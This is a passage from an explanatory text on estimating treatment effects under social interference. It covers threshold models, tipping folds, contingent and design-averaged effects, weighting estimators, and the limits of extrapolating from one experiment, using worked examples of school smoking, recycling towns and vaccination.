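The response curve describes a very large population. In a smaller one, the mix of thresholds differs by chance from the distribution they were drawn from, and near a fold this difference can decide the outcome. Granovetter supposed that a city has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of such crowds contain no instigator (a person with threshold 0), so nobody riots. Another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1, so the instigator riots alone. About half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds. Granovetter applied the same reasoning to family planning programmes, which can have different results in areas where average preferences are nearly the same.

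Fontanari (2026), in an earlier paper with the same title as the one with Ishikawa, solved the model exactly for a crowd in which one person is certain to act and the others have evenly spread random thresholds. The average share of people who act is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the crowd's size, so on average about 12 people act in a crowd of 100 and about 125 in a crowd of 10,000. The chance that everyone joins is exactly 1/N in a crowd of N people. With other distributions, a single instigator may not be enough to start a large cascade in a very large population. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) shows that the chance of a large cascade in such cases falls exponentially with the size of the crowd. A large cascade needs enough people with low thresholds at every stage, because it stops when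 no one else's threshold has been met.

Ishikawa and Fontanari worked out how chance blurs the jump in the recycling town. At the fold itself, in a very large population, half of the towns stall with about a quarter of households recycling and half reach full recycling. The average is 62.5 percent, but no town ends near it. Chance matters only within a window around s = 1/9 whose width shrinks in proportion to N to the power −½. Their limiting formula implies that the probability of a full cascade rises from 5 to 95 percent between treated shares of about 10.4 and 11.8 percent in a town of 10,000 households, and between about 11.04 and 11.18 percent in a town of a million.

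These figures somewhat overstate the chance of a cascade, because small irregularities in the thresholds can stop one in a town where the formula predicts it. The error shrinks only in proportion to N to the power −1/6, so halving it takes a population 64 times as large, and in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations it was still visible with 10 million people. "Chance" here refers to what a planner doesn't know, since the thresholds and the assignment fully determine the outcome in the model.

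Further from the fold, finite size has a milder effect. Similar towns with the same treated share will differ a little in how much they recycle, and the standard deviation of these differences is proportional to the social multiplier. In towns of 10,000 households, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points at a treated share of 5 percent and 1.0 point at 10 percent. Growing differences between similar groups are therefore another possible sign of a fold ahead, though in practice they may be hard to separate from lasting differences between the towns.

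These results assume that people follow their thresholds without error. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds, with a mean of 25 and the critical standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. They then let people act by mistake, or fail to act by mistake, about 3 percent of the time, mostly when participation was close to their threshold. Every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, so small random errors by individuals made group outcomes much more predictable. The benefit was small in groups of 10, where too few people make errors to bridge the gaps between thresholds.

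This result makes sense because, averaged over a large group, random errors have the same effect as a wider spread of thresholds. Errors like those Macy and Evtushenko used raise the effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15, and Granovetter's crowd is past its fold at that value. They also found that errors can set off a cascade in groups with too few instigators to start one otherwise. A real group may therefore jump at a smaller treated share than its thresholds alone would imply.

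### The direction of the response

The size of the response depends on the exact spread of thresholds, but treating more people never lowers participation as long as more action by some people never makes others less inclined to act. Suppose two identical towns start with only treated households recycling, and the second town has all the treated households of the first plus some more. In every round, households in the second town see at least as many others recycling, so at least as many of them recycle. The second town therefore settles at a recycling rate at least as high as the first's. The highest equilibrium cannot fall either, because treating more households in a town already at that equilibrium gives nobody a reason to stop recycling.

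The Milgrom and Roberts theorem that applied to the school also applies to the towns. Economists call results of this kind monotone comparative statics. The proof uses only the ordering of outcomes, not slopes, so the theorem holds whether an equilibrium moves smoothly or jumps. In *Comparing Equilibria*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) turned the approach into a general method and pointed out that it works for large, discrete changes as well as small ones.

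The guarantee covers only the highest and the lowest equilibrium. The unstable equilibrium in the recycling town falls as the programme expands, from 44 percent of households recycling when 5 percent are treated to 28 percent when 11 percent are treated, so fewer households need to start recycling by accident for the rest to follow. The result doesn't rule out a fall in recycling if a town switches from its high equilibrium to its low one during the expansion. It also doesn't limit the size of a rise, so treating an extra 1 percent of households may raise recycling by one percentage point or by 78.

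### Friends, neighbours and networks

Granovetter also considered people who give more weight to their friends than to the rest of the group. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and that a bystander has a threshold of 50 percent. If the bystander has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, the rioters' weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the bystander joins.

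In Granovetter's simulations, friendships like these mostly prevented riots. The original crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, most often ended with a single rioter, because the next person gave too much weight to friends who were not rioting. In the altered crowd, friendships occasionally got the riot past the missing threshold, but it rarely grew beyond five or ten people. An equilibrium is thus sensitive to who knows whom mainly when it is close to a fold.

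Recent simulations suggest that who treated people interact with can matter as much as how many people are treated. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people on grids and on networks that combine local ties with a few long-distance ones. Most people adopt whatever the majority of their neighbours do, with some memory of earlier rounds. A committed minority never changes its behaviour but can move by swapping places with neighbours. In many set-ups the whole population eventually adopts the minority's behaviour, and movement speeds this up most. The share of committed people needed to convert a population therefore depends on how much time is allowed, which a model of equilibria alone leaves out.

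*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) varies how strongly people conform, how much better a new norm is than the old one, and the shape of the network. Long-distance ties could speed up the new norm, but they could also hold it back by exposing its early adopters to people who still followed the old one. Where conformity was strong, even an advantageous norm could fail if its first adopters had too few connections to one another. On such a network, whether the group has passed its fold depends on which people are treated as well as how many, so treating a cluster of neighbours is a different intervention from treating the same number of scattered people.

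## What an experiment in one population can estimate

An experiment in one school or town does not reveal the potential outcomes in which the same people would settle at a very different level of smoking or recycling. Menzel finds that, without a model of how people influence one another, the causal effects a researcher can still estimate are those of changing one person's circumstances while leaving the rest of the assignment unchanged.

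### Effects that depend on the assignment

Suppose the school of 100 tosses a coin for each student, and 40 followers and 10 always-smokers take the course. In the highest equilibrium, the 20 always-smokers and the 40 untreated followers smoke, 60 students in total. Any one of these untreated followers would stop smoking if they took the course. Any one of the 40 treated followers would smoke without it, because 60 of the other 99 students smoke. Always-smokers smoke either way. The effect of a student's own treatment is therefore −1 for 80 students and 0 for 20, so the average effect is −0.8.

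In symbols, this direct effect is

τ(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1; D₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0; D₋ᵢ)],

where D₋ᵢ is the realised assignment of everyone except person i. Each bracket is a separate thought experiment that starts from the real assignment and changes one person's treatment. The thought experiments could not all happen together, because the rest of the assignment would then no longer be fixed.

The assignment D appears on the left-hand side because the effect depends on it. If the coin had put 60 followers on the course, only the always-smokers would smoke, and the direct effect would be zero.

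Menzel extends the idea to spillover effects using an exposure, a summary of the treatments that a researcher thinks matter for a person. For example, a student's exposure could be the share of their friends who take the course. The thought experiment then changes the treatments of one student's friends to produce a chosen exposure, such as 75 percent, and leaves everyone else's treatment unchanged. The contingent average exposure effect is the difference between the average outcomes at two exposures.

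The researcher does not have to assume that the exposure captures all the interference. It rarely does when people respond to one another's behaviour. If it did, its effect would be the same under every assignment.

A contingent direct effect can be the right quantity for some decisions. In an example from Menzel, a regulator deciding whether to approve a vaccine may care mainly about the benefit to the individual patient, given how common the disease is. An institution deciding whether to require the vaccine for its employees also has to count the infections each vaccination prevents in others.

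### The weighting estimator

If each person takes the course with probability π₀, independently of the others, the researcher can estimate the direct effect by

τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [DᵢYᵢ/π₀ − (1 − Dᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − π₀)].

The first term adds up the outcomes of treated people only, because Dᵢ is 0 for everyone else. It divides by π₀ so that treated people also stand in for those whose treated outcomes were not observed. If a fair coin assigns treatment, each treated person counts twice. The second term does the same for untreated people, dividing by 1 − π₀, their probability of being untreated. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

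In the school, 10 treated students smoke, all of them always-smokers, and so do 50 untreated students. Each smoker counts twice, so the estimated smoking rate is 20 percent with the course and 100 percent without it. The estimated effect is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, equal to the true direct effect. If 12 always-smokers took the course instead of 10, leaving 48 untreated smokers, the estimate would be 0.24 − 0.96 = −0.72, although the true effect would still be −0.8.

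Menzel proves that the estimate's error averages to zero over all the assignments that the coin tosses could have produced. The error here is the difference between the estimate and the effect at the assignment that occurred, so which effect the experiment estimates depends on the tosses and isn't known beforehand.

Once the assignment is known, the estimate may be biased. Suppose exactly 50 followers take the course, so that only the 20 always-smokers smoke. If any one of those 50 had not taken it, that student and the 30 untreated followers would all smoke. The direct effect is therefore −1 for 50 students and 0 for the others, an average of −0.5. But no follower in the data smokes, so the estimate will be close to zero. Draws with fewer treated followers slightly overstate the effect on average, and the errors cancel over the whole design.

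In a large population, the estimate is likely to be close to the contingent effect under fairly weak conditions. The main condition is that one person's treatment changes other people's outcomes very little on average. This still allows a few people to have a large influence on everyone, and the researcher's exposure to leave out most of the interference. In a school of 10,000 with the same proportions of each type and a fair coin, about 95 percent of draws would give an estimate within 0.025 of −0.8. Even with such a precise estimate, the researcher could not tell that 1,000 further courses for followers would cause smoking to collapse.

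### One treated share for everyone

One reason is that all the students in the experiment have almost the same number of treated schoolmates. With 50 of the 100 students on the course, each treated student has 49 and each untreated student has 50. Comparing these students therefore cannot show how smoking would change if 75 were on the course. To estimate that, a researcher needs other schools with different treated shares, as in a saturation experiment.

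When people respond mainly to a few friends, chance does create some variation in the share of their friends who are treated. Suppose that 40 percent of a town is treated at random and a researcher wants to know what happens to people when 60 percent of their friends are treated. Among people with 10 friends, about 17 percent will have at least six treated friends. Among those with 20 friends, fewer than 6 percent will have at least twelve. With 100 friends, only about one person in 24,000 will have at least sixty.

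Menzel's general estimator handles this by weighting each person according to how much more likely their friends' treatments would be under the new policy than under the experiment. For a person with N friends, k of them treated, the weight for a change in the treatment probability from p₀ to p₁ is

(p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

For a change from 40 to 60 percent, a person with 12 treated friends out of 20 has a weight of about 5, and a person with 8 has a weight of about 0.2. As the number of friends grows, the estimate depends on a few unusual people with very large weights. This kind of estimate is impossible in a population where everyone interacts with everyone.

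If an experiment treats 40 percent of a town, comparing people with many treated friends to people with few measures the spillover effect at that treated share, because the rest of the town has settled at the behaviour that goes with 40 percent. People with many treated friends could behave quite differently after a town-wide expansion.

### Equilibria that did not occur

The estimates also apply only to the equilibrium in which the experiment took place. Suppose two recycling towns have identical households, and 5 percent of households are treated in each. In one town 6 percent of households recycle, and in the other, which once had a large campaign, everyone does. In the first town a household's own treatment raises its probability of recycling by 0.99. In the second it has no effect, because an untreated household recycles anyway. A researcher could estimate the effect accurately in either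 town without learning anything about the other equilibrium.

Menzel works this out for a model in which outcomes respond smoothly and the intervention changes everyone's circumstances only slightly. Each assignment then has a finite number of equilibria. The estimator reweights the outcomes people chose in the equilibrium that occurred, so it describes how outcomes would shift near that equilibrium. If another assignment would have led the group to a different equilibrium, the estimate does not include the difference between the two.

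The derivation requires the equilibrium to be regular, which means roughly that a small change in treatment moves it only a little. The equilibrium is not regular at a fold, because the adjustments to a small change no longer die out there. The smooth theory therefore applies to a town on either side of the fold, but not to a town crossing it.

### Effects at a distance

If the equilibrium stays the same, a researcher might still hope to predict the effect of treating everyone by adding up smaller effects. In Menzel's smooth model this is possible in principle. The total effect of a small intervention is

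τ_total = τ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_S,

where τ₀ is the direct effect and τ₁ is the average effect on a person of treating all of that person's friends. The next term, τ₂, is the effect of treating everyone whose shortest connection to the person runs through one intermediary, and so on up to the longest distance in the network, S.

The number of people usually grows quickly with distance. If everyone has 10 friends and their circles of friends hardly overlap, there are 10 people at distance one, 90 at distance two and 810 at distance three. The share of those 810 people who are treated will be nearly the same for everyone in the experiment, so the data contain almost no information about τ₃.

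Treating people in clusters creates more variation, but the gain is limited. Menzel studies a design in which each cluster receives one of two treatment probabilities. On a network laid out like a map, this design can in principle give estimates for any probability between the two, though the estimates become unreliable at distances much greater than a cluster's width. Except in some special cases, on a large random network where people have many links but their friends are rarely friends with one another, the estimation weights become extremely large if the policy's treatment probability differs from the two used in the experiment.

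The distant terms would not matter if they were tiny. The central assumption of *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (Leung, 2021) is that treatments further away may affect a person, but by an amount that shrinks towards zero with distance. Leung shows that this holds in a standard linear model whenever people adjust by a fraction β, less than one, of the change in their friends' average behaviour. The effect of treatments more than s links away is then at most a constant times βˢ.

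This reassurance weakens near a fold. In the recycling town, the corresponding fraction is the number of further households that each recycling household prompts to recycle. It is 0.32 when 5 percent of households are treated, 0.75 at 10 percent and 0.93 at 11 percent. Across these three treated shares, chains of more than five steps account for 0.1, 18 and 63 percent of all the recycling that one additional recycling household eventually sets off, including its own. On a network where each step usually leads further away, a researcher who measured effects up to five links out would capture nearly all of the total effect when 5 percent of households are treated, but about a third of it when 11 percent are.

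Proposition 4.1 in Menzel's paper describes what the distant effects have in common. It assumes that influence can travel between any two people in the network and that the equilibrium is stable. In slightly simplified notation, the average change in outcomes is then

(effects through chains of up to s steps) + λˢ · w̄ · T∞,

plus a remainder that fades faster than λˢ. The number λ, which is below 1, is the factor by which influence eventually shrinks at each further step. T∞ is a global exposure,

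T∞ = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ,

in which xᵢ is the change in person i's treatment and vᵢ measures how far the consequences of treating that person spread. Finally, w̄ is the average strength with which people respond to T∞.

After enough steps, then, a person is hardly affected by which distant people are treated, because they all contribute to a single number, T∞, that is the same for everyone. A researcher could estimate w̄ only by comparing people with different values of T∞, and one experiment in one connected population has only one value. In a well-mixed town where all households respond alike to treatment, T∞ is the change in the treated share multiplied by a constant.

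No other way of analysing the same data would supply the missing variation, so replacing the weighting estimator would not solve the problem. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) takes a similar position on the total effect. It cites earlier work by Basse and Airoldi showing that, under similar conditions, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the total effect as the population grows, even if the researcher knows who influences whom.

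### Patient zero

Sometimes the hidden global condition is whether one particular person is treated. In what Menzel calls the patient-zero scenario, a disease can enter a population through a single person whom nobody can identify in advance. Anyone in contact with an infected person becomes infected unless an effective vaccine protects them.

Suppose 1,000 people are all in contact with one another, the vaccine always works, and half of them receive it at random. If patient zero is unvaccinated, all 500 unvaccinated people fall ill. Any vaccinated person would have fallen ill without the vaccine, so the direct effect is −1. If patient zero is vaccinated, nobody falls ill. The vaccine then makes no difference to anyone except patient zero, so the direct effect is −0.001.

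The weighting estimator performs well in both cases. Only one person in a thousand has a large influence on others, so the average influence is small and the estimate is close to the effect at the realised assignment. But the two estimates are very different, and an experimenter who gets one cannot tell from it that the other was possible. If 60 percent of the population were vaccinated, there would be a 60 percent chance that nobody fell ill and a 40 percent chance that 40 percent did. An experimenter who saw half the population infected would probably predict only the second outcome.

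The researcher may also be unable to learn the total effect. Suppose that the 1,000 people live in two villages of 700 and 300 with no contact between them. Vaccinating everyone instead of no one prevents 700 infections if patient zero lives in the larger village and 300 otherwise. If the experiment happens to vaccinate patient zero, there are no infections, and the researcher cannot tell which village was at risk. If the researcher vaccinated everyone, they would learn that the vaccine protects patient zero, whoever that is, but not how far the disease would have spread without it.

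### The size of the errors

A researcher who ignores interference can predict the outcome at a new treated share by taking a weighted average of the estimated outcomes with and without treatment. In the school with 50 students on the course, the estimated smoking rates are 20 percent with the course and 100 percent without it. If 75 students took the course, the predicted rate would be 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 percent. If the same proportion of followers and always-smokers take the course, 50 students include 40 followers and 75 include 60. Sixty followers is beyond the fold, so the true rate at the highest equilibrium is 20 percent.

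The table applies this arithmetic to the school at its highest equilibrium and to the previous section's recycling town at its starting point of little recycling. The fourth row uses the full marginal effect instead.

| Experiment | New treated share | Prediction | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, 50% treated, 60% smoke | 75% | 40% smoke | 20% |
| School, 75% treated, 20% smoke | 50% | 20% smoke | 60% |
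| Town, 10% treated, 17% recycle | 12% | 19% recycle | 100% |
| Same town, using the full marginal effect | 12% | 24% recycle | 100% |
| Town, 12% treated, 100% recycle | 10% | 100% recycle | 17% |

The second row shows that a null result can be badly misleading. The estimated effect with 75 students on the course is zero, so the school might cut the programme to 50 places to save money. If the highest equilibrium then occurs, smoking triples. If the students instead stay as close as they can to their current pattern, smoking remains at 20 percent, as predicted. The experimental results would be the same in both cases.

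A single experiment does not identify the full marginal effect in the fourth row, but researchers could approximate it by treating 10 percent of the town, then 11 percent, and measuring recycling each time after it had stabilised. Extending a straight line through those two points gives a recycling rate of only 28 percent at a treated share of 12 percent. The slope is much steeper than the direct effect, but linear extrapolation still cannot predict that the equilibrium will disappear.

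Predictions for treating everyone can be accurate even when some predictions for intermediate treated shares are wrong. In the school, the direct effect of −0.8 at a treated share of 50 percent equals the total effect of treating everyone, a fall in smoking from 100 to 20 percent. A straight line between those two rates also gives the correct rate of 60 percent at the experiment's treated share, but it misses the drop at a treated share of 62.5 percent.

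### Effects averaged over the design

Sävje and colleagues also start from the effect at one assignment, which for direct effects is the same quantity as Menzel's. Because there are far too many of these effects to study separately, one for every possible assignment, they take the average over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced.

Sävje (2024), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, applies the same idea to exposures generally. Researchers have usually used an exposure both to define the effect of interest and to describe how interference works, and Sävje argues that they should separate the two. An exposure such as "75 percent of this person's neighbours are vaccinated" can define a useful effect even if other people's vaccinations also matter. The effect is then the difference between people's average outcomes at two exposures, where the average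 is over the treatment assignments the design could produce.

A specification error is the gap between a person's actual outcome and that person's average outcome at the same exposure, and it reflects whatever the exposure misses. The weighting estimator is unbiased for the averaged effect however large these errors are. In a large population, the estimate converges to that effect if different people's errors are mostly unrelated, because the errors cancel, but it stays uncertain in a population of any size if many people's outcomes depart from their averages in the same direction at the same time.

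A jump creates errors of the second kind. Suppose that a very large school gives each student a place with probability 62.5 percent, which puts the expected number of treated followers exactly at the fold, and that the highest equilibrium always occurs. In about half of the draws, the number of treated followers falls short of the fold and every untreated follower smokes. In the other half, no untreated follower smokes. An untreated follower's average outcome is therefore one half, and the specification error is plus or minus one half, with the same sign for all untreated followers in a given draw. The contingent direct effect is −0.8 in the draws where untreated followers smoke and 0 in the others, and its average over the design is −0.4.

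The weighting estimator gives about −0.8 or about 0. Menzel defines a separate effect for each draw, so by that definition the estimate is accurate every time. Sävje's target is a single number, −0.4, so the estimate misses it by about 0.4 every time, no matter how many students take part. Sävje anticipates this problem, giving the example of a market with two or more equilibria, and suggests either running the experiment in several isolated markets, each with its own equilibrium, or choosing a design under which one equilibrium is almost certain to occur.

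The two approaches agree away from the fold. With a treatment probability of 50 percent, almost every draw in a very large school falls on the same side, and both effects are −0.8. A design that satisfies Sävje's second remedy therefore gives a stable, precise estimate but no information about the jump. The averaged effect also depends on the design, since it is −0.8 for any treatment probability below 62.5 percent and 0 for any above it. Sävje's condition identifies what goes wrong near a fold, which is that one event moves everyone's outcome together. But Sävje acknowledges that a researcher generally cannot test the condition, and someone who has seen one draw does not know that another might have come out differently. Menzel's definition always gives the researcher a well-defined effect to estimate, but that effect may not carry over to another draw of the same lottery.

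*Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024), a reply to Sävje, accepts the statistical result but disputes its practical value. One large positive effect does not show that a programme will do good, because the programme may also change other exposures whose negative effects cancel it. The reply argues that evaluating a policy generally requires a correct description of the interference, which Sävje's approach was meant to avoid assuming.

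Even with a correct description of exposure, the average outcomes at each exposure determine the result of a policy only if the policy gives everyone the same chance of each exposure, according to *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (2025). Suppose the possible exposures are having no treated friends, one, or at least two. If a town treats everyone, people with a single friend end up with one treated friend and most others with at least two. The average outcomes do not show how each of these groups responds, so they only place bounds on the result, and the bounds can be wide. In a well-mixed school with a lottery, everyone has practically the same chance of each exposure, so the condition holds. But an experiment with half the students on the course never produces the exposures that occur when three quarters take it, so it cannot supply the averages needed to predict the result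 of that policy.

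## Conditions under which local estimates extrapolate

To predict what will happen at a treated share that nobody has tried, a researcher has to make an assumption about how people respond to one another. They might reasonably assume that responses are linear, that peer influence is weak, that it fades with distance in a network, or that random changes of mind keep groups from getting stuck. Any of these assumptions, if true, would remove the jump in the intervention's effect.

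### Linear responses

In the linear-in-means model, a person's outcome is a straight-line function of their own treatment and of the group's average outcome Ȳ:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βDᵢ + γȲ.

As in the school example, αᵢ is the person's own inclination, β the strength of the treatment and γ the influence of the others. Blume and colleagues derive the model from preferences in which people weigh a private benefit against a penalty that grows with the square of their deviation from the group. The more people want to conform, the closer γ is to 1.

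In a large group with treated share p, averaging both sides gives Ȳ = ᾱ + βp + γȲ, where ᾱ is the average of the αᵢ, and therefore

Ȳ = (ᾱ + βp)/(1 − γ).

The average outcome is a straight line in the treated share p, with slope β/(1 − γ). The full marginal effect is therefore the same at every p and equals the total effect, so β and γ are enough to predict the result of any programme. In the cigarette example, β is −4 and γ is ½, which gives a total effect of −8.

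A researcher cannot estimate γ from one well-mixed group, because everyone in it faces the same average. A saturation experiment solves this by randomising the treated share across groups. The researcher regresses outcomes on each person's own treatment and on the group's treated share. In the model the two coefficients are β and γβ/(1 − γ), both −4 here, and their sum is the total effect. The sum is still correct if other people's treatment also influences a person directly, as when Ana passes on what she learned in the course. The researcher then cannot separate that influence from γ, which is Manski's reflection problem, but predicting the total effect does not require separating them.

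A single experiment on a network may be enough to extrapolate. Menzel describes a method by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin that uses the treatments of friends' friends, which affect a person only through the friends' behaviour. Ignoring influence that travels back to its source, the effect shrinks by the factor γ with each further step. A researcher who can measure the effect at one and two steps can therefore calculate the more distant effects that the experiment cannot measure.

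A linear model rules out multiple equilibria by assumption, because a straight response line crosses the diagonal only once. A researcher who fits this model will therefore never find a fold. If γ is above 1, the single crossing is unstable and the formula β/(1 − γ) gives an effect with the wrong sign. With β = −4 and γ = 1.5, for example, it implies that a course that discourages smoking would raise it by 8 cigarettes a day.

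An experiment could refute the linear model's prediction that the average outcome across groups of equal size depends only on the total number of people treated, not on how they are divided among the groups. Blume and colleagues make a similar point about moving people between groups. Suppose two recycling towns of equal size start with little recycling. If each treats 10 percent of its households, 17 percent recycle in both. If one treats 20 percent and the other none, everyone recycles in the first and nobody in the second, an average of 50 percent. The linear model predicts the same average in both cases.

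Passing a test of linearity is less informative than failing it. If the school draws names from all its students and the highest equilibrium occurs, treated shares of 0, 25 and 50 percent give smoking rates of 100, 80 and 60 percent. These points lie exactly on a line, but the smoking rate at a treated share of 75 percent does not. Linearity is most credible for quantities such as cigarettes per day and for small changes, since smooth responses are nearly straight over a short range. It is less credible for large changes in the share of students who smoke, which must stay between 0 and 100 percent.

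### Weak peer influence

For a yes-or-no choice, suppose each student in the school has the score α + βD + γm plus a random taste, where m is the smoking rate that students expect. Tastes follow the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. The probability of smoking is then Λ(α + βD + γm), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the logit model of Brock and Durlauf, with the two choices coded as 0 and 1. With treated share p, students' expectations are correct when

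m = pΛ(α + β + γm) + (1 − p)Λ(α + γm).

The slope of Λ is Λ(1 − Λ), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when Λ is one half. If m rises by one point, the right-hand side rises by at most γ/4 points. When γ is below 4, the right-hand side rises more slowly than m, so the two can be equal only once. The school then has a single equilibrium at every treated share, whatever α and β are, and that equilibrium moves smoothly as the programme grows.

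The same calculation shows that the social multiplier is at most 1/(1 − γ/4). If γ is at most 2, the full marginal effect at any treated share is between one and two times the direct effect there. At γ = 3.9 the multiplier can reach 40. Smoking in such a school would still change continuously as the treated share rose, but a planner might not be able to distinguish a rapid change from a jump.

The limit of 4 is specific to the logistic distribution. More generally, the equilibrium is unique if the density of people's thresholds stays below 1, and a larger γ raises that density by bunching the thresholds more closely. In the logit model the density peaks at γ/4, which gives the earlier condition that γ is below 4. If tastes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is √(2π), or about 2.5. Kim (2020), in *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference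 and Noncompliance*, proves that the equilibrium is unique below the limit for any network in which people respond to the expected average choice of their neighbours. If there were two equilibria below the limit, the person whose probability of acting differs most between them would have to have a smaller difference than the largest among their neighbours, which is a contradiction.

A coefficient above the limit permits several equilibria but does not guarantee them. Take γ = 6, α = −2.5 and β = −2. Write A for the probability that an untreated student smokes and B for the probability that a treated one does. Rearranging the equilibrium equation gives

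p = (A − m)/(A − B),

so each smoking rate m can occur at only one treated share. At m = 0.90, A is 0.948 and B is 0.711, which gives p = 20 percent. At m = 0.71 the formula gives 34.7 percent, and at m = 0.60 it gives 32.6 percent. The treated share peaks at 34.7 percent, which is the fold. Beyond it the only equilibrium is a low one.

The table compares this school with one where γ = 3, α = 0.4, and the course is equally strong. Both schools start with 96 percent of students smoking, which is the only equilibrium in either when nobody takes the course.

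| Treated share | Smoking rate, γ = 3 | Smoking rate, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 94% | 94% |
| 30% | 89% | 83% |
| 35% | 88% | 8% |
| 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 100% | 40% | 1% |

An experiment that treats 10 percent of students would hardly distinguish the two schools. The direct effect is −19 percentage points in the first school and −20 in the second, and the full marginal effects are −0.22 and −0.30. The second school's low equilibrium first appears when about 8 percent of students are treated, so a researcher could not find it before the programme starts.

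The limit also depends on people responding to what they expect others to do. Krauth found that when friends see one another's actual choices, any positive influence gives some groups two equilibria. The behaviour of any one pair of friends can then jump, but a town made up of many separate pairs will not jump as a whole, because the pairs switch at different treated shares.

### Influence that fades with distance

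Leung's condition of approximate neighbourhood interference limits how much the treatments of distant people can affect a person's outcome. Suppose the treatments of everyone within s steps of a person stay fixed, and everyone else's are redrawn using the same lottery. Let θₛ be the expected absolute change in that person's outcome, maximised over all people. The condition requires θₛ to shrink to zero as s grows, at a rate that does not depend on the size of the population.

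If distant treatments matter this little at every treated share, whatever the distant people receive, then an arbitrarily small rise in the treated share cannot make the average outcome jump. Suppose everyone has 10 friends, so that about 100 people are within two steps of any given person. Raising everyone's chance of treatment by a tenth of a percentage point changes at least one of those people's assignments with a probability of about 10 percent. The average of a yes-or-no outcome can therefore change by at most about 10 percentage points plus θ₂. Counting more steps and then choosing a small enough rise makes both parts of this limit as small as one likes.

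Leung's proof for the linear-in-means model requires only that γ is between −1 and 1, but the proof for threshold behaviour, which Leung calls complex contagion, requires more. In that model, people act if enough of their friends acted in the previous period, and the process runs until nobody changes. A person is susceptible if they would abstain when none of their friends act and act when all of them do. A distant treatment can reach someone only through a chain of susceptible people. The proof works if the expected number of such chains, starting from any person, shrinks geometrically as the chains get longer.

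This condition is demanding. If everyone has 10 friends and is equally likely to be susceptible, it requires that fewer than one person in ten be susceptible. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and it counts even people who would act only if all 10 friends did, who rarely pass influence on. Influence may therefore fade in many networks that fail the condition. It also fades when peer influence is weak enough. In the logit model on a network, each step passes on at most a fraction γ/4 of a change, so with γ = 3 at least a quarter of the change disappears at every step.

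The approach fails in a dense network. If every student in a school responds to every other, no two are more than one step apart. Leung's condition then holds trivially, because there are no distant treatments. Leung therefore also requires that the number of people at each distance, weighted by how much their treatments matter and summed over all distances, be a negligible fraction of the population. This rules out such a network.

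This condition also fails near a fold. On a network that responded like the recycling town, influence would fade quickly with distance in an experiment at a treated share of 5 percent, but hardly at all at 11 percent, just short of the fold. As Leung notes, the condition depends on the lottery as well as on the network, because treatment can change who is susceptible. A researcher who finds that effects fade with distance at one treated share would have to repeat the measurement to learn whether they also fade at others.

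### Random switching

The models so far give each person a fixed taste, so a group can remain at a high equilibrium forever. Suppose instead that people reconsider from time to time and draw a new random taste whenever they do. A finite group will then eventually reach every pattern of behaviour from any starting point. The fraction of time it spends in each pattern approaches a single long-run distribution, which does not depend on where the group started. This distribution changes smoothly with the treated share, so long-run average behaviour does not jump.

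Blume and colleagues report a result of this kind for a dynamic version of the logit model, in which the population spends most of its time near the equilibrium with the highest average utility. The difficulty is how long the long run takes. Consider a school with γ = 6, α = −3 and no course, which has stable equilibria at 7 and 93 percent and an unstable one at 50. If students reconsider one at a time in random order, the long-run probability that k of the N students smoke is proportional to

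C(N, k) × exp[αk + γk(k − 1)/(2(N − 1))],

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k students out of N. As N grows, an even split becomes rarer, relative to 93 percent smoking, by a factor that grows roughly like e^(0.115N). The school has to pass through an even split to get from one stable rate to the other, so the average wait grows at the same exponential rate and doubles with every six extra students.

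| Students | Average wait for smoking to fall from the high to the low equilibrium, if each student reconsiders about once a day |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7 months |
| 50 | 18 years |
| 100 | 5,500 years |
| 200 | 550 million years |

A school leaves the high-smoking equilibrium only if many students quit by chance while most of their schoolmates still smoke. A few students often quit, but they usually start again before enough others join them.

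Suppose a school of 100 introduces a mild course for everyone that lowers each score by 0.1, from α = −2.95 to α = −3.05. Over the long run, smoking averages 92 percent without the course and 8 percent with it. A school that begins at its high equilibrium will fall from 93 to 92 percent soon after the course starts, but the average wait for the rest of the decline is several centuries. An evaluator who returns after three years will almost certainly find an effect of about one percentage point. The long-run average is a smooth function of the scores, but in a school of this size it is so steep that extrapolating it would be no safer than extrapolating across a fold. Within a few years, large and rapid changes in such a school still happen mainly where an equilibrium disappears.

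These waiting times are based on the assumption that people change their minds independently. A scandal about a tobacco company might move half the school in one week, and the wait would depend on how often such events occur. Where people respond only to a few neighbours, a small cluster can switch by chance and the change may spread, so the wait need not grow with the size of the population. Random switching is therefore a reasonable basis for extrapolation in small groups that researchers have seen move back and forth between patterns, but a poor one for groups that have kept the same pattern for years.

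### The assumptions in applied work

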